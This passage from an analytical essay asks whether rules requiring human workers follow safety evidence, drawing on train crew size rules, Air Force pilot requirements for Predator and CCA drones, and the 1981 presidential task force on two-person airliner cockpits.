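Review costs money as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states that review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as ten hours lost, so a full check saved time only at error rates above 4.5 per cent. Outside an experiment, the cost of review and the loss from an error often fall on different people. An employer pays for the reviewer's time, while a patient or passenger suffers most of the loss from an error, so the employer will tend to find review too expensive even where it is worthwhile for everyone as a whole. The reviewer is paid for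 that time, and so will tend to favour review even where it is not worthwhile.

The catch rate also depends on how much time the employer allows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. If rushing cut the first reviewer's catch rate from 40 to 10 per cent and wrongful overrules stayed the same, the break-even point would rise from 2.4 to about 9 per cent. Managers may not notice the lower catch rate, because they see the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones that get through. An employer can therefore rush a useful check until it no longer helps, then cite the poor results as a reason to abolish it.

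### Why rare disasters resist proof

This calculation requires measurable error rates. A hospital can collect thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but airline crashes are so rare that even a long record without one proves little.

If each flight independently has probability *p* of an accident, the chance of no accident in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* flights without an accident, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where the absence of a side effect in a trial does not establish that the drug never causes it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking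 how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new cockpit arrangement has fewer than one accident in 5 million flights, an airline would need about 15 million flights without an accident. At a thousand flights a day, that would take 41 years. An arrangement twice as safe as the target, with one accident in 10 million flights, would still have a 78 per cent chance of at least one accident during those 15 million flights. After one accident, the airline would need nearly 24 million flights in all to reach the same confidence.

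Showing that two arrangements are equally safe is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. The US Federal Railroad Administration reviewed seventeen years of accident reports but had no record of how many miles one-person crews had run, so it could not calculate their accident rate or compare it with that of larger crews.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying more common events, such as missed warnings in a simulator or near misses in service. Such studies can show within months that one arrangement lets more mistakes through than another. But estimating the difference in crashes from a difference in missed warnings takes judgement, and the people best placed to make that estimate usually belong to the occupation or work for the manufacturer.

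### Who has to prove it

When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof. The train crew dispute is an unusually clear example because the regulator has ruled for each side.

In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed, and found that one person could have applied enough hand brakes to secure the train. The US regulator proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019 it dropped the proposal because its data did "not establish that one-person operations are less safe", and tried to stop states from setting their own minimum. The rail unions objected, in SMART's *FRA just reduced the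 prospects of a safer railroad industry*, that the regulator treated the lack of data as a reason not to require two-person crews, but not as a reason to disallow one-person crews. A federal court threw out the decision in 2021, partly because the lack of data did not justify what amounted to a national one-person rule either.

The 2024 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring a large railway that wants to run one-person crews to satisfy the regulator that they will be "as safe or safer" than crews of two. The regulator cited some new facts, including longer trains and a rate of accidents caused by human factors that rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. But it also relied on six research reports that it had found insufficient in 2019. In her dissent from the Eleventh Circuit ruling, Judge Branch wrote that the regulator had not connected the rise in accidents to crew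 size, or identified a single accident caused by having one crew member instead of two. The majority answered that demanding statistical certainty would force the regulator to "sit and wait" for accidents.

Both judges had a point. By the rule of three, proof can take decades of operation, and whoever must prove equivalence will then usually lose, whichever arrangement is safer. In 2019 the supporters of two-person crews lost because they had to show that smaller crews were less safe. Since 2024 the large railways have had to show that smaller crews are no less safe, which they could not do with accident statistics alone. They may still succeed, because a regulator can accept a risk assessment instead of an accident record, but the regulator must then decide how much to trust the assessment's assumptions. Anyone who wants to fly an airliner with one pilot has the same difficulty showing an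 equivalent level of safety.

An occupation that already has a human requirement can therefore keep it by maintaining doubt about the evidence, and an employer can avoid a new requirement in the same way. So the fact that a rule has long existed, or long been absent, is weak evidence of whether safety requires it. It can still be reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person, if a mistake could destroy a town and caution mainly costs wages. The case for this is much stronger if the rule also allows the missing evidence to accumulate. The 2024 rule partly does, because smaller railways may keep their established one-person operations and any railway that wins special approval must report safety data every year. But a large railway needs that approval before it can run the trains that would supply the data.

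## Why did the US Air Force insist on trained pilots for its drones?

Unlike the railways, the US military tried two arrangements at the same time. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Air Force had rated pilots fly its MQ-1 Predator drones and land them by hand. The Army assigned its drones to enlisted soldiers with no experience flying crewed aircraft and used software to land them. In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of weapons buying, told reporters that the Air Force was losing aircraft because of its approach.

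His criticism conflated who should control a drone with how much of the flying that person should do by hand. The Air Force already had one drone, the large RQ-4 Global Hawk, that landed itself with a rated pilot in charge.

### Landing through a soda straw

A Predator crew consisted of a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station. A crew at an airfield such as Kandahar in Afghanistan launched the aircraft over a local radio link, then handed it to a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, who flew the mission by satellite and handed it back for the landing. Commands from Nevada took time to reach an aircraft thousands of miles away, and this delay mattered little in cruise but a great deal just above a runway.

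The local crew still had a hard job. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the wing at Kandahar, compares the pilot's view to looking through a soda straw. Pilots typed commands on a keyboard, and a Predator was so light at the end of its mission that it was hard to land in a crosswind.

The Army's Shadow, a smaller drone, landed automatically. A ground radar tracked a transponder on the aircraft, and software calculated how far it was from the correct glide path and sent it corrections to its speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the aircraft outside set limits, the software broke off the approach and tried again. An executive at AAI, which supplied the Army's control stations and had an interest in promoting the system, told Route Fifty that it had flown over 100,000 missions and had caused very few landing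 incidents, but gave no rate.

According to *Rated to Fly*, a 2008 report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force wanted rated pilots partly because aviation authorities required people qualified to fly on instruments in controlled airspace. It also believed that rated officers coped better on a battlefield, where they had to fly near crewed aircraft and fire weapons at short notice. The Air Force could ask the aviation authorities to change their rule but could not ignore it. Its belief about battlefield skill could be tested, for instance by training two groups and comparing them in a simulator.

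Drone operators disagreed about how useful experience in crewed aircraft was. An Army sergeant who had operated drones in Iraq said in The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* that previous training in crewed aircraft was "irrelevant". Blair and Helms, two Air Force officers who had flown both crewed aircraft and drones, wrote in *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First* that the drone itself was easier to learn than its surroundings. They had to think about satellite coverage, because losing the link meant losing control, and their ability to judge an engine by its sound and vibration faded. Their account suggests that only some of a pilot's skills carried over to drones.

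### What Young's figures support

Young said that the Air Force had lost a third of its Predators and that pilots and their control stations were to blame for many of the losses. *Young Slams AF Over UAVs* (2009) reports that his spokesman then corrected the numbers. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the most serious class, which at the time meant a death or more than $1 million of damage. The Pentagon blamed human error for 36 per cent of these, "many of those attributable to ground station problems". About 15 per cent happened during landing.

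About ten of the 65 Predators lost, or 15 per cent, crashed on landing. Young told Defense Daily that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses, or about eleven, so he was in effect assuming that it would have saved all of the aircraft that crashed on landing. His office's larger estimate, a 25 per cent cut in the mishap rate, also counted improvements to the ground stations. Ten aircraft over fifteen years is a real loss, and preventing it may have been worth the price of the equipment, which nobody had yet estimated. But most of the crashes had other causes. The spokesman also admitted that the Pentagon had no similar crash data for the Shadow to support the claim that the Army did better.

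Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air Force Association publishes, presented the Air Force's side of the argument. It said that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator and that the Global Hawk's was too heavy for it. The Pentagon had told the Air Force to get as much surveillance to the war as it could, and the service was keeping 35 patrols in the air at once. The Army's version of the Predator, the Sky Warrior, would land itself but was years from combat. Moving landing crews close to the runway had already reduced accidents by removing the signal delay.

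This is a reasonable defence of not grounding aircraft for a refit in 2009, but it does less to explain why the Air Force had no such system in development after fifteen years of flying the Predator. Young said he had told the Air Force to move as fast as possible, and that "it will not surprise you that the Air Force is resisting this".

### Was the Army's way safer?

The available mishap rates do not settle whether trained pilots made drones safer. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) cites a review of mishaps up to 2003 that found 32 per 100,000 flying hours for the Predator and 55 for the Hunter, an Army drone. The Hunter was a different machine, so the gap does not prove that pilot training made the difference. The Army's Shadow was not a fair comparison either, since it was smaller and stayed within radio range of its control station.

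Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed the reports on all 30 of the Predator's Class A mishaps up to 2006. Investigators named equipment as a cause in thirteen of the first fifteen. They blamed operators for twelve of the next fifteen, which all happened between 2004 and 2006. Over the same period, the mishap rate fell from 23 per 100,000 hours to less than 11, close to that of the F-16 fighter in its early years.

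The pilots' experience was also falling. Early Predator pilots had served at least two tours in another aircraft, but by 2006 the average was one. The overall mishap rate still halved, which suggests that reliable engines mattered more than the pilots' earlier experience. But all the Class A landing mishaps came in the last three years, when the number of crews more than doubled. Those landings lend some support to the case for experienced pilots, although a rush of new crews would probably cause trouble under any rule about who may join.

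The control station was partly to blame. The Air Force had taken the Predator almost straight from a technology demonstration into war, and problems with the controls and displays were still a cause or major factor in almost half of the later mishaps. Analysts differ widely on how many such crashes to call human error, partly because the classification is a matter of judgement. One Pentagon study attributed 16 per cent of the Predator's failures to human error, while a researcher working for the aviation regulator found human factors in 67 per cent of its mishaps. Young's figure of 36 per cent lies between the two and is no more reliable.

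Drones' accident rates looked worse than those of crewed aircraft largely because drones were newer. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack jets. But the Predator fleet had flown only about 141,000 hours in total, while the A-10 fleet had flown more than four million. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) compared the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, with six crewed aircraft at the same total of hours flown. For three of them, the cumulative Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours were as follows.

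| Total hours flown | MQ-9 Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| 337,500 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The Reaper's rate was significantly lower than the F-16's and not significantly different from those of the other five, though the F-22 had a lower rate than the Reaper at every point. The significance tests deserve little weight because Jaussi and Hoffmann applied a test designed for counts to cumulative rates, each of which includes all the earlier mishaps. They acknowledge that this is not the test's usual use. The similar shape of the curves is more convincing. Still, Air Force pilots flew every aircraft in the table, so we can't tell from the comparison how an Army operator would have done with a Reaper.

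The Army's later record suggests that automatic landing does not remove human error. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, written for the Army's safety centre, Koch (2021) attributes an average of 41 per cent of mishaps with the Gray Eagle, the Army's new name for the Sky Warrior, to human error over five years. For the Shadow, the human share rose from 17 per cent to 40 per cent, and the mishap rate nearly doubled while flying hours fell by more than half. Koch counts a wider class of mishaps than Young does, so the Gray Eagle's 41 per cent does not mean that its crews did worse than the Predator's. The human share can also rise simply because engines fail less often.

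Koch's examples are more useful than the percentages. One crew failed to load terrain data, and the drone flew into the ground. Another launched in the wrong flight mode, so the nose dropped immediately after take-off. A third set up the data link incorrectly, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. Working through a checklist with discipline would have prevented these mishaps, but skill with a control stick would not. Pilot training does teach that discipline, but a much cheaper course can teach it too.

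### A job few pilots wanted

Most pilots were not glad to fly drones, which suggests that they had not insisted on the work to protect their jobs. Spinetta (2013), in *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, recounts that the Air Force first staffed its drones with medically disqualified pilots and others who had not volunteered. One Predator commander called his team the "sick, lame, or lazy". General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, admitted in 2008 that its policies had turned drone crews into a "leper colony".

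Over five years, the share of drone officers promoted to major fell from 96 to 78 per cent, while in other fields it stayed between 91 and 96. Spinetta, himself an Air Force officer, concedes that this is partly because many of the people sent to drones had not been strong performers. But the Air Force had chosen to send them, so that explanation also reflects badly on it.

Pilots who become generals almost always command a wing first, but drone officers had only one wing to command, while fighter pilots had 26. The drone wing, at Creech, had eight squadrons, compared with the usual two or three in a fighter wing. When the Air Force created more drone squadrons, it placed several of them in wings led by officers from other kinds of aircraft. The board that chose commanders in October 2012 had no drone category. Candidates needed 50 recent hours in their category of aircraft, and hours flying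 a drone did not count, even though the Air Force allowed only pilots to fly the Predator.

In February 2013 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, created a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people who affected combat from a distance, such as drone crews. It ranked above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected, and Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled it two months later. The episode shows how little prestige the work had, but the objections came from well beyond the Air Force and were mainly about honouring people who had faced no physical danger.

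These facts fit professional identity better than job protection. Pilots could look down on drone duty and still believe that anything with wings needed a pilot. They may also have feared losing jurisdiction to another service. The sergeant in The Register thought the Air Force wanted to take drones away from the Army "as a matter of principle". Acting on that principle meant that individual pilots gave up cockpits for ground stations.

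### Generals who pushed the other way

Some Air Force pilots promoted drones rather than blocking them. Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two officers writing in War Room, an Army War College journal, sharply criticise Air Force culture and describe staff officers laughing at a briefing on the Predator in the 1990s. But they also credit General Ronald Fogleman with winning control of the programme for the Air Force and General John Jumper with arming the aircraft. Both were fighter pilots. *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017), written by another general after he retired from the service, argued for getting more out of remotely piloted aircraft.

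Usefulness and funding may explain the services' decisions about drones better than attitudes do. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, used documents and interviews to study ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes. The services adopted a drone when it filled a gap in their capabilities and had steady funding. Culture strengthened or weakened the result but did not determine it. This is good evidence against the idea that the Air Force rejected drones out of vanity. It is less relevant to the rated-pilot rule, because a service can buy hundreds of drones for sound military reasons and still insist on a pilot for each.

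Overwork also caused some of the damage that critics attributed to low status. *Grounding the RPA Force* (Washuk, 2016), a paper by an Air Force major, describes crews working shifts of 13 hours or more, six days a week. Between 2014 and 2015 the number of drone operators fell from 1,366 to about 1,000, which was 62 per cent of what the service needed. The Air Force was also short of 520 fighter pilots, even though their job was considered prestigious.

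Culture probably mattered most in deciding which doubts the Air Force took seriously. Spinetta compares drones with the first intercontinental missiles. In the 1950s General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, argued that missiles would become reliable only after long experience in the field. Yet he consistently ranked them last for funding, which would have prevented the Air Force from gaining that experience. General Thomas White, who was not a bomber pilot and had spent much of his career as an attaché, overruled him in 1954.

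### How the requirement loosened

The Air Force relaxed its rule because it ran out of pilots. In 2008 it began sending 100 graduates a year from ordinary pilot training straight to drones, and announced a trial course for officers who had never flown. In October 2010 it opened a separate training programme for drone pilots, in a career field it called 18X, as Lyle reported in *Air Force officials announce remotely piloted aircraft pilot training pipeline*.

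By 2014 a Pentagon colonel was telling Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Are RPA Pilots the New Normal?*, that people trained this way were "delivering combat effects right out of the gate". The colonel was responsible for combat aircraft and so was unlikely to say otherwise, but the safety figures show no sign of a disaster. *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, an Air Force article by Stanley from the same year, gives a combined loss rate of 3.23 per 100,000 hours for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. This low rate makes it unlikely that the new pilots were much worse than the old ones, but it does not prove they were as good, because the aircraft and procedures had also improved.

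The Air Force moved more cautiously with enlisted airmen, who came next. It opened the Global Hawk to them, and a general said in 2016 that they would follow the "exact same program" as other drone pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congress then ordered the service to use enlisted pilots more widely. Kinney and Rayman note that the Air Force still confined them to the Global Hawk, which is unarmed, flies largely by computer and already had more officer pilots than it needed. There may be an argument for having an officer answer for a missile strike, but it concerns responsibility and has little to do with flying skill.

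By the time the Reaper gained automatic take-off and landing, the Air Force had extended the idea of a pilot to cover drone operators rather than abandoning it. Creech Air Force Base's *18X hits major milestone* celebrates a career drone pilot who earned the service's highest pilot rating, which takes fifteen years and 3,000 flight hours. Washuk had instead recommended that the service treat drone operators as a different profession with its own standing, because he thought calling them pilots invited a comparison with people in cockpits that they would always lose.

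### Fighter pilots as quarterbacks

The newest drones need much less piloting. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are jet-powered drones that the Air Force wants to send into battle alongside crewed fighters. It has ordered two types, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and plans a fleet of at least 500 by 2032. In December 2026, four CCAs flew to Florida for their first large exercise, as Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*.

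One layer of software in a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) keeps the drone flying safely, and another, the mission autonomy, chooses tactics. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who leads the unit working out how to use the drones, called the mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" at a panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). His unit treats it like a student, first checking that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then giving it harder tasks. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs had flown in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics by November 2026.

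Jensen, a Reaper pilot, built up the unit with an F-35 pilot. He said the pairing sounded like the start of a bad joke, and ten years earlier people might have taken it as one. But the people who will direct CCAs from the air are fighter pilots. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving high-level orders to an FQ-44. F-22 pilots will be the first to do this in service, using a tablet and a data link.

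Commanding drones from a fighter is one option among several. In April 2026 members of Jensen's unit ran an FQ-44 prototype from a rugged laptop on the ground. They loaded the mission plan, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and sent new orders during the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The first operational CCA unit, in California, will need far fewer people than an ordinary drone squadron, and the Air Force does not intend it to train the fighter pilots. The training those pilots will get is still unsettled. "We're not there yet," Brigadier General David Epperson, whose centre develops tactics, told the February panel.

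The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also leaves open who should be in charge. As revised in 2023, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop for every shot. The directive also doesn't specify an occupation, so a ground operator with the right information could satisfy it as well as a fighter pilot.

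There are good arguments for having fighter pilots control the drones. They are close to the drones and can see how the fight is developing, and a nearby data link may be harder to jam than one through a distant satellite. But they already have their own aircraft to fly. Jensen described the mental burden of managing extra aircraft as "quite high", though he expects it to fall as the software improves. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, warned in December that operators in general already face more than they can handle, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. A pilot who has to approve a lethal decision while dodging a missile may accept the software's recommendation without checking it. The Air Force could give the same simulated missions to fighter pilots, Reaper pilots and newly trained operators,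 some in the air and some on the ground, and count how many mistakes planted in the software's recommendations each group catches.

### Did the requirement follow the evidence?

By the five tests, the rule that only rated pilots could fly the Predator had more to do with the pilots' occupation than with safety evidence. The Army, where fighter pilots did not set the policy, judged that enlisted operators could do similar work. The Air Force relaxed its rule because of a shortage, without any new finding about safety. It had required a kind of officer when it could have required training in instrument flying, airspace procedures and weapons, which is roughly what a separate drone course has to cover. Losses did not visibly rise after the Air Force opened the job to people who had never flown a crewed aircraft, although better aircraft could have hidden a small increase. Most of the testimony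 on either side came from people with a service, a career or a product to defend.

Airspace rules gave the Air Force a legal reason to start with instrument-rated pilots. Using the most thoroughly trained people available was also a sensible precaution in the early years, when nobody knew how a drone would behave. That precaution became hard to justify once the Air Force was short of crews and still had not tested whether cheaper training would be enough.

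Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand, but they had no fixed objection to automatic landing, since the Air Force let software land the Global Hawk. In 2009 it had no automatic landing system light enough for the Predator. It was slow to get one, and Young may have been right that pride was part of the reason, but wartime demand and the aircraft's hasty design explain most of the delay. By his own office's figures, the delay accounted for about ten of the 65 Predators lost.

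## Why did airliners go from three crew members to two?

During the 1970s, US airlines flew some jets with two people in the cockpit and others with three, through the same airspace and under the same regulator. Even on the same model, the Boeing 737, United used three pilots while almost every other airline used two by the end of the decade. These differences produced the kind of records that the Air Force never had for its drones, although airlines did not assign crews at random. Airlines then dropped the third crew member from new jets and have not brought the position back.

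### From mechanic to monitor

The third crew member was usually a flight engineer. In FAA World (1981), the staff magazine of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency's historian Nick Komons traced the job's origins. Pan American began carrying mechanics in 1933 because parts of Latin America had few facilities for repairing aircraft. On its Boeing 314 flying boats, the engineer could reach the engines in flight. On TWA's Stratoliner in 1940, the engineer mainly took over manual work from the pilots.

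That work grew with the four-engine airliners that entered domestic service after the Second World War. A DC-3 had 188 instruments, switches and other items that needed the pilots' attention, and a DC-6 had 445. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, wanted an engineer on every four-engine airliner, as on Lockheed's Constellation, where an engineer with a separate panel looked after 395 of the 629 items. The airlines replied that automatic carburettors and better gauges had made the pilots' job easier. These counts could not settle the argument, since a pilot may touch one switch once a flight and another every few minutes.

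By the mid-1960s, designers could automate most of the flight engineer's duties or safely give them to the pilots. Douglas simplified the systems of the DC-9, a twin-engine jet, and put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot.

### A rule based on weight

After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, President Harry Truman appointed a board to investigate air safety. On its advice, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, held hearings and in 1948 required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. Komons calls the rule odd. None of the crashes was caused by the lack of an engineer, and the rule did not cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, which was involved in most of them.

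The DC-6 was over the limit but had no engineer's station, so the engineer had to ride in a folding jump seat, out of reach of the controls. American Airlines protested that there was "nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do". The board had introduced the rule to relieve pilots of mechanical duties. When that reason did not apply to the DC-6, the board replied instead that the engineer would be an extra pair of eyes.

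The board also left open whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight airlines chose mechanics, four chose pilots and United used both. ALPA would not admit engineers as full members, so most of them formed their own union. This led to a long fight in the cockpit over jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense. At one airline, relations became so bad that crews chalked lines on the floor to mark who was responsible for what.

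In 1956, the pilots' union, ALPA, resolved that a qualified pilot must fill every crew position on the coming jets. One jet could do the work of three DC-7s, and pilots feared for their jobs. Publicly, the union argued for the policy on safety grounds, saying that pilots would coordinate better with one another and that a third pilot could replace a colleague in an emergency. But several airlines had already promised the third seat to their flight engineers. To avoid a strike, they added a third pilot as well, making a crew of four. The extra pilot had no meaningful duties and was soon nicknamed the "featherbird".

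The Allied Pilots Association's *APA History* quotes a regional vice president of ALPA who resigned over "grave personal misgivings" about how the union was carrying out the policy. Removing the fourth crew member took nearly six years of labour trouble and a presidential commission, and by then ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines. Since a trained engineer already occupied that seat, this part of the dispute was about which occupation should have it.

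### The third pilot on the 737

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test. Manufacturers now had to show that the crew they proposed for each aircraft could safely operate it. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots, and in 1967 it approved the 737 for two as well.

ALPA had anticipated this, and in November 1966 it adopted Article XX, a policy that required three pilots on every new type of jet. Komons's second instalment in FAA World (1981) describes the result on the 737, where the third pilot sat in the jump seat. An FAA inspector could claim that seat without notice, so airlines could not give its occupant any essential duties.

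Some neutral parties did see a safety benefit in a third pilot. After a long evaluation at United, federal arbitrators decided that two pilots should eventually be enough for the 737, but that a third would contribute to safety while the plane was new. In 1971, another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly it with two because Aloha had light traffic and good weather. A different arbitrator kept three pilots at Wien, where conditions were more like United's.

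Most of the airlines with a third pilot then negotiated an end to the position. Piedmont's pilots gave it up for higher pay and shorter hours, and Frontier's made a similar deal. Wien's pilots went on strike for 21 months before they accepted a crew of two. Pilots probably wouldn't have traded away the third position if they thought it was essential to safety, but they could reasonably have done so if they thought the benefit was small.

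The final dispute was over the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 that burned much less fuel than older jets. By one estimate, a third pilot would cost an airline $200,000 a year for each aircraft, because keeping one jet busy took four crews. ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, without claiming that two were unsafe. Its president, J. J. O'Donnell, argued that a third pilot was valuable for the same reason as a backup system. Homer Mouden of the Flight Safety Foundation thought the union sincerely believed this and was also influenced by the wish to keep jobs.

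### The 1981 Task Force

The FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA threatened a one-day national stoppage for 2 March 1981. To prevent it, the new transport secretary announced that President Reagan would appoint an expert panel, and said O'Donnell had promised to accept its findings.

The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) examined whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the jets that would follow it. The task force had 120 days to decide. Its members were Fred Drinkwater, a NASA pilot; Howard Leaf, an Air Force general; and John McLucas, who had once run the FAA, the agency he was now judging. None of them worked for an airline, a manufacturer or a union. They held ten days of public hearings, observed dozens of flights from the cockpit, visited manufacturers and had NASA and Air Force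 specialists analyse the safety records.

The pilots interviewed tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Those who flew in crews of three doubted that crews of two were as safe, while those who flew in pairs thought they were. ALPA had split the same way in 1974, when its executive board ruled that an earlier stretched DC-9 needed three pilots and a larger board, led by pilots who flew DC-9s, overruled it. A shared interest in jobs cannot explain why pilots disagreed with each other, so habit probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

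### What the accident records showed

Both sides brought accident studies, and the Task Force found that the results depended heavily on which accidents and aircraft each study included. An FAA study found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the Task Force applied the FAA's own criteria more consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents, and the two-person rate became slightly higher than the three-person rate, though not significantly. Boeing claimed that two-person jets had a better record. ALPA produced the opposite result by adding older propeller aircraft to the two-person group.

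The Task Force therefore started again from the raw records of 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. In 74 of them, investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
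| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The Task Force found only the difference in the first row statistically significant, and that difference has little to do with crew size. Most of it came from the Boeing 747, which was flown by a crew of three. Many of the 747's recorded accidents were injuries from turbulence.

The last row favours three-person crews, but it is also misleading. Dividing one rate by the other shows that the average flight lasted about 1.8 hours with a crew of three and 0.9 hours with a crew of two. Crew-related accidents happen mostly at take-off and landing, so counting them per hour makes aircraft that fly short trips look worse.

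That leaves crew-related accidents per departure as the fairest comparison, but it is imprecise. The rates imply that about 23 of the 74 accidents involved two-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to about 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The Task Force called the two records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe". The figures rule out a much higher accident rate for two-person crews, but not a moderately higher one.

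Two-crew and three-crew aircraft differed in many ways besides crew size, so the 737, which flew with both, is a useful comparison. The Task Force found no significant difference between 737s flown by two and those flown by three, although few airlines still used three. The accident files did not help either, because no investigator had considered whether crew size mattered.

Some of the evidence supported the union. In a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often, and reported more trouble with distractions. When three-person crews saw another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member spotted it first in 37 per cent of cases, slightly more than an equal share. The Task Force set these reports aside because they were voluntary and unverified, and because neither accidents nor rule violations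 showed a matching difference. Those are fair reasons not to rely on the reports alone, but altitude errors, like near misses, may reveal a small loss of safety that accident counts would not show.

### Workload and incapacitation

Douglas measured workload by listing each task the pilots had to do and comparing the time it took with the time available. The company conceded that this left out mental effort. It also ran a "mini-airline" with the FAA, in which pilots from both flew realistic routes for three days at a time and dealt with equipment failures and simulated emergencies. The pilots then rated their own workload, and all of them judged that two people could operate the aircraft safely.

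ALPA objected that averages hid the busiest moments and that test pilots were not typical airline pilots. It also pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors even though their workload never became high, and asked what would happen when the workload was high. Its main proposal was to fly the same demanding scenarios in a simulator with two-person and three-person crews.

The FAA said it had no suitable simulator. McLucas and colleagues rejected the comparison for a different reason: differences in training, personality and cockpit design would probably hide any effect of crew size. This is the weakest part of their report, because testing enough crews would average out such differences, and an effect too small to find in a simulator would have been even harder to find in the accident records they were willing to rely on. They accepted the Douglas tests as the best available at the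 time.

The Task Force counted 59 cases between 1971 and 1980 in which a crew member fell ill or otherwise could not continue. Ten happened in two-person crews and 49 in three-person crews, and none led to a fatal accident. The rate per hour flown was 1.3 times higher in three-person crews because there were more people to fall ill. In a cockpit designed for two, the remaining pilot could reach all the controls, but if the engineer collapsed in a cockpit designed for three, a pilot might have to get up to help and set the engineer's controls. The Task Force concluded that incapacitation was no more dangerous with two crew members than with three on domestic flights, and asked the FAA to make every airline train its crews for it.

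### The verdict and its conditions

All three members agreed that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 had not yet flown, so the members were more cautious about them. They found that a crew of two could "potentially" operate these aircraft safely as designed, provided that each type passed its own certification.

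To improve that certification, they also recommended that airline pilots join the FAA's test teams, that the agency hire more software experts, and that manufacturers test combinations of broken equipment, since an airline may legally dispatch an aircraft with some of its automation out of order. They said very long flights, such as those over eight hours, would need relief crews. Other recommendations, including collision-warning systems and fewer interruptions from the cabin, addressed dangers that ALPA had cited as reasons for a third pilot.

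The Task Force refused to accuse either side of acting only out of self-interest, and it praised ALPA's record on safety. But it noticed some inconsistencies in ALPA's position. ALPA called the skies "hostile", yet demanded a third crew member only on certain new jets, not on other aircraft flying in the same traffic. It also wanted the third person to help look for traffic, but supported a sideways-facing engineer's seat with a poor view out.

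### After the third seat

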